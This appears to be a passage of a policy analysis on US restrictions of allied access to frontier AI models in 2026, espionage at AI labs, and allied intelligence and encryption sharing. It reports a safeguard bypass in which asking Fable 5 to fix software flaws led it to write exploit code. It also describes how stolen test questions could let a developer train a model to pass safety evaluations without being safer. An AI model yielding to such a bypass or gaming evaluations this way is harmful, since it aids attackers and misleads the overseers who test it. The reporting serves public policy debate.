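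Late notice leaves more data exposed because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. According to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, if data must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, the data is at risk if someone can break the old encryption in less than *x* + *y* years. The NCSC wants organisations to replace the encryption on their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, about four years from now. For records that must stay secret for ten years, *x* + *y* is therefore about 14, and an attack developed before the end of 2040 could expose some of them. An ally that starts a year later and works at the same speed adds a year to that period.

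Britain has kept its 2030 deadline, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The gap doesn't show that Britain is missing something, because two companies can change their software much faster than a whole country can. But the organisations that know most about the weaknesses are treating the work as urgent.

### If a spy turned up at a lab

In a hypothetical case, an American lab stores patient records for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and holds secret test questions from AISI. In March, its security team discovers that an engineer has been copying both for a foreign government. The table shows who would have to tell whom.

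| Possible warning | Is there a duty? |
|---|---|
| Lab to the FBI | Generally not, unless the lab is cleared for classified government work |
| Lab to the NHS | Yes for personal data, without undue delay, under British data protection law |
| Lab to AISI | Only if their agreement requires it |
| Lab to the state of California | Under its frontier AI law, only if someone stole model weights and this led to death or injury |
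| Lab to the EU's AI Office | Yes for a serious security breach involving the model, usually within five days, if the lab signed the safety code |
| FBI to MI5 | Normally yes if the spy took classified British material; otherwise no general duty |
| MI5 to Canada | No, and it would need American consent to pass on the FBI's information |

American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people, including foreigners, of threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but this duty would not cover stolen test questions.

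The NHS is therefore in a better position than AISI, even though a foreign government might want the test questions more. A developer who had the questions could train a model to pass AISI's tests without making it safer. If AISI didn't know about the theft, it would keep trusting the results and might send the lab new questions while the engineer was still there.

The lab might also delay a warning at the FBI's request, because each extra person who knows makes the engineer more likely to notice the investigation. A testing agreement could deal with this by requiring the lab to tell one named, security-cleared British official within a few days. That official could stop sending new material without giving a reason.

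Some espionage would trigger almost none of these duties. If the engineer had memorised the questions and never touched the patient records, the lab might not regard the incident as a data breach.

### How widely to share

The main argument for telling few allies is that any of them might leak. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Five Eyes intelligence to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. If each of five governments had an independent 5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them leaked it. Sharing with the whole European Union would add many more recipients. Fair Observer's *Europe’s Split With Washington Is Growing* (2026) argues that EU institutions are badly exposed to foreign spies because the EU has no dedicated counterintelligence body.

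The United States has also failed to protect secrets. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was arrested for posting classified documents online, some of them about allies. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* describes European agencies' worries about the United States dismissing experienced intelligence officers, and about senior officials discussing military strikes in a Signal chat that accidentally included a journalist. Allies that doubt Washington can protect their secrets may share fewer of them.

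The United States would lose a lot if they did. Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched it attack the State Department, and warned the Americans. A similar warning about a spy at a lab could come from any country where a foreign service makes a mistake. Allies also train many of the labs' researchers. The Netherlands and Japan make machines needed to produce advanced chips, so American efforts to keep such chips from China depend partly on their cooperation. Allies are already moving towards greater independence in intelligence, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). Britain likewise developed its own nuclear weapons after Congress cut off its access to American nuclear information in 1946.

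There is a strong case for sharing the details of an attack narrowly, but a much weaker one for restricting a warning, because an ally can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind. Rival mathematicians can infer from even a bare warning that there is something to find. But once the NSA had published its warning, they could already infer this, so keeping allied governments ignorant of which systems were most urgent protected less.

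Allies also have reasons to want more than a warning. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing encryption would cost American federal agencies alone about $7 billion over ten years. Europeans also worry about having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their systems, according to *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026). They have some reason to worry. The NSA promoted a method for generating random numbers that many cryptographers came to believe contained a deliberate back door, and the American standards agency withdrew it in 2014.

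A reasonable compromise would be to let a few security-cleared mathematicians from each close ally check the findings in person, without taking copies home. Their governments could then use their own experts' advice to decide how quickly to act, and perhaps a few dozen more people would learn the secret.

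## Events of 2026: allied access to American frontier models

In 2026 the US government twice restricted allies' access to new American models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and it lifted the last of the controls 18 days later. By September the White House was asking Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, a request it reportedly dropped in October. In June officials were worried about foreign intelligence services using the models, not about spies inside the labs. The reasons reported in September did not include spying.

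### Who got Mythos first

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through the Project Glasswing programme. AISI also got the model and published its results that month. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

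EU bodies had to wait for access. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reached an agreement in early June to use the next version, Mythos 5. ENISA began testing it only in September, after Anthropic had released a newer model that the agency couldn't use.

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, but the White House also had a say. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays a Washington Post story in which officials said they had reviewed and approved a list of 111 organisations. The arrangement was apparently informal. An executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary system under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

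On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. It also released Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to everyone. American agencies and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Britain therefore still had early access to Anthropic's models three days before the Commerce Department intervened.

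### The June order

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon. Its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws in it. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

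Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was too narrow to be a serious danger. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

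The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and led Anthropic to shut both models down worldwide. The letter's licence requirement covered AISI's British testers as well as Anthropic's foreign staff.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered their foreign employees. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved, after a request from the administration.

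The department withdrew its remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company was still in talks with the government about when its international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. A security team at a European bank could therefore use Fable 5 but might still be waiting for Mythos 5, the version meant for people defending networks.

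The allies also had no assurance that it wouldn't happen again. In its letter of 30 June, the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice or appeal. NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, just after the dispute ended.

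### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, and that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. Anthropic announced that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad.

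On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

It isn't clear when the White House first made this request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had launched that model more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House asked well before the public heard about it, or Anthropic restricted the model without a specific request. The first seems more likely, because an unnamed official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every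 new frontier model that comes out".

AISI kept some access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, at around the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. A policy of testing in the United States first would allow this if the American tests finished early enough to leave AISI time before the launch. The effect on Britain therefore depends a good deal on how long American agencies take. If a company plans to release a model in four weeks, three weeks of American testing would leave AISI one week, and four would leave it none.

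### Where access stands in December

The White House reversed its decision in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report that Butcher summarises. American developers may again give AISI their models before release. The White House and the two companies did not immediately confirm this to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

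Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico story and the Telegraph story. Mythos 5.1 launched 40 days before the reported reversal. The reversal only permitted the companies to share their models, so Anthropic may not have then given AISI Mythos 5.1.

AISI clearly still works closely with OpenAI. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do, so OpenAI must have given it special access. But the report came out after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, so it doesn't by itself show that AISI had the model before the launch.

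Britain's position in December is therefore much better than it was in September, but it is still insecure for the same reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The White House used no public legal order in September either. It made a request, and Anthropic, at least, appears to have complied. After the June order, a company had good reason to think that refusing might harm it.

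### Were spies the reason?

"Espionage" could refer to three risks here. An insider might steal a model's weights from the lab. A hostile intelligence service might get an account, or use a partner's, and hack with the model without stealing it. An allied government might receive a secret and leak it. Nearly all the evidence from June concerns the second risk.

| Restriction | Reason given | Who gave it | Was fear of spying involved? |
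|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview limited to selected organisations, April | It could help hackers | Anthropic | Not in the stated reason |
| Korean phone company loses access to Mythos, June | Alleged ties to China | Unnamed officials | Probably |
| Foreigners barred from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Hostile military intelligence might use them; safeguards could be bypassed | Commerce Department letter; Sacks | Partly |
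| Mythos 5 returned only to American institutions, 26 June | These partners had adequate safeguards | Commerce Department letter | Partly |
| Mythos 5.1 withheld from AISI, September | None, beyond coordination with the US government | Anthropic | No public evidence |
| US agencies to test before AISI, September | The companies are American; US systems should be secure first | Unnamed official | No public evidence |

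The 12 June letter is the best evidence that spying mattered. It warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter. News Times (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a danger without offering evidence, which is also how Anthropic described the letter.

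But the wording may reflect the law more than what officials feared most. The department relied partly on a rule that lets it require a licence by letter when it finds a risk of use by hostile military intelligence, so an official who only wanted a product with faulty safeguards off the market would have had reason to write much the same thing. The executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models, which left export law as one of the few quick tools, and a convenient one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

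The rule was a poor fit for an order this broad. Mayer Brown notes that the rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and that using it to justify a worldwide requirement for every foreigner was unprecedented. The law firm also questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software generally doesn't count as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

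Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, when a congresswoman pressed Kessler about the decision, he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". His answer put an official reason on the record, but it didn't identify who might have misused the model or how.

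### The China suspicions

An anonymous source familiar with the matter said that the White House imposed the export controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials never raised the suspected access in their talks about the bypass and the export controls, and Sacks's public account of the decision mentioned only the bypass.

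If officials believed a Chinese group was using Mythos, it would have made sense to tell Anthropic, which could have cut off the group's access. They might have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source. But the only public evidence so far is one unnamed person's account, which is weak.

The claim about SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile phone company, is more detailed. Officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the approved 111 and took several days to identify them. One was a Korean phone company with suspected ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relays a Wired story, the White House asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, and Anthropic did so immediately.

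SK Telecom has small ties to China, although it says it has none. It still has an investment worth about $17 million in a joint venture with state-owned China Unicom, as well as seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024. The White House may have been more worried about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese chips and energy. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion, and the reports don't mention an objection to that.

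heise's *Anthropic* presents the SK Telecom dispute as the trigger for the June order. The Washington Post's sources said that officials had been considering export controls for weeks because of it. Wired, on the other hand, reported that nobody had threatened controls when SK Telecom lost access, and that the order followed the separate argument over Amazon's findings. All of this could be true if the dispute had made officials distrust Anthropic before Amazon called. It is hard to see it as the main cause, though, since Anthropic had already removed the company that worried them.

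### Misuse explains June better

How the dispute ended is better evidence of the department's concerns than the anonymous briefings are. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The filter makes it harder for customers to misuse Fable 5, but it would not stop an employee from copying the weights. If the department had mainly feared theft by insiders, it would probably have demanded tighter security inside the company.

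On 26 June it also let Anthropic's foreign employees back, before it let ordinary Americans use Fable 5. That order is strange if you think some of those employees might be foreign agents. The Information reported that officials had earlier considered keeping foreign staff at American labs away from frontier models, so someone in the government had apparently worried about insiders. That worry doesn't seem to have much influenced how the department settled the case.

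Concern about hostile intelligence services influenced who got Mythos 5 back. According to Axios, the department examined the risk of "diversion", meaning the model reaching someone unauthorised, and then approved a list of named institutions. Foreign employees of an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but an unlisted British company could not. The department seems to have been more comfortable with foreigners at an organisation it knew than with organisations abroad.

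The official explanation also has a problem. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code as Fable 5 had. The order therefore couldn't have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls. The best defence of the order is that officials didn't yet know how much further the bypass might go. Fable 5 is built on the same model as Mythos 5, so a broader bypass could have given everyone hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release.

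Domestic politics may have made the government's response harsher. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the government's response. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

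OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, but it too had to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. So the feud with Anthropic can't explain why the administration wanted control over powerful models, though it might explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes to comply. Sacks would attribute that difference to Amodei's refusal to cooperate.

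Commercial advantage is the least convincing explanation for the June order. The order took an American company's best product away from customers at home and abroad, a few weeks after the company filed to go public. Amazon, whose warning started the dispute, is Anthropic's largest investor, with about $13 billion in the company. OpenAI might have gained some customers, but it faced restrictions too within two weeks.

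### September was about going first

The official who spoke to Politico said AISI had to wait "Because they're American companies". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing a new model with partners. If this is true, Washington was trying to give its own defenders a head start, and the delay does not imply that it thought AISI had been careless or had a spy on its staff.

The rest of the public record fits that explanation fairly well. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, either that same month or shortly before, and the White House restored AISI's access to other companies' models within weeks. A government that had just discovered a leak at AISI would probably have taken longer to restore access. Leaving the models with the labs would also have made less sense if the concern was foreign spies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI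 companies' security could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Some British officials saw the decision on Mythos 5.1 as a sign of growing protectionism among American AI companies, the Financial Times reported. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A government with that view might see a foreign institute's testing of every American model before release as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

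A wish for control therefore seems to explain the September events better than fear of espionage or commercial rivalry. There is no public sign that AISI passed a model's secrets to a British competitor, and no British company has a model that could obviously have benefited. But the evidence is thinner than for June, when there were letters, company statements and testimony from a named official. The September request and its withdrawal are known mainly through unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor OpenAI has explained them in public. There could be a classified reason, including one about spies, that these reports do not mention.

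### Washington's case

The American government's argument is stronger than some of its critics admit. A model like Mythos 5 can find weaknesses in software that American banks, power companies and agencies use. Until they fix those weaknesses, anyone else with the model could find them too. Nolan reports that, according to officials, no other model on the market in June was as capable as Mythos, and any later model reaching that level would have to go through the government before release. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, stressed that the department had settled its concerns about Anthropic in two weeks.

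Testing at home first also doesn't have to exclude allies, who could get access later. Each extra organisation that holds a model before release is another place from which someone could misuse it, and American officials can't supervise a British institute as closely as they can supervise CAISI. Those officials also answer to American voters if something goes wrong.

However, AISI might find problems that the Americans miss. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If each institute independently had a 70% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw before release, using both would raise the chance to 91%. In reality they would probably miss some of the same flaws, so the benefit would be smaller. American users would benefit as well as British ones. The two institutes tested models jointly in 2024, which suggests they don't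 have to take turns.

The argument for a head start is also weaker when countries use the same software. American and British banks often run the same operating system, and if a British bank's copy stays unpatched, attackers can use it to reach an American bank's customers and suppliers. The head start makes most sense for systems that only the United States uses, such as military networks.

### How allies responded

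The British government avoided a public quarrel. After the news about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic", and pointed to the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Narayan lobbied in private, apparently successfully. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common international safety standards. Such standards could give Britain some influence over American models without depending on American goodwill.

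Politicians outside government were blunter, especially in June. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, described the shutdown as a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building its own capable AI.

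These complaints are all about dependence on the United States, not American secrecy as such. The two are related, because a country with its own frontier model doesn't need a foreign company's permission to find out what such a model can do.

It is too early to say whether the restrictions will lead allies to build one. The European Commission has a package of policies for technological independence, and in July it published a plan that includes secure access to advanced AI. But Europe had wanted more independence for years, and the Commission must have started work on the plan well before the June order. The same is true of decisions by French and German domestic intelligence agencies to replace software from the American company Palantir, since an agency can't choose a new supplier in a few days. The German Marshall Fund article treats these decisions as part of the same trend, although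 Palantir doesn't train frontier models. It also concludes that full technological independence is neither achievable nor a practical goal for Europe.

Some allies may turn to Chinese models instead. According to the German Marshall Fund article, the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't stop anyone from using them. This doesn't show that allied governments have switched. A hospital that switched to escape Washington's decisions would also have to consider its dependence on a Chinese supplier. South Korea moved closer to Anthropic, even though its largest phone company, SK Telecom, had just lost access to Mythos. On 17 June, while the models were still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul, signed an agreement with the science ministry and named SK Telecom among its local partners.

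AISI could also make itself less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British companies that check AI systems, and to do more research on verifying what models and AI agents do. They think it would be a useful honest broker because it is independent of both AI superpowers. McBride was harsher, calling any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Safety standards and research still can't fully replace early access, because British officials can't learn from them what a particular unreleased model can do.

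There is no public evidence that any ally has reduced the intelligence it gives Washington because of these restrictions. According to the German Marshall Fund article, trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists remained robust because of years of joint operations. American officials were also still sharing information with allies, and had told Britain's cyber agency about the cryptographic weaknesses by early December. But an ally that withheld intelligence would probably not announce it, and the relevant files may stay closed for decades.
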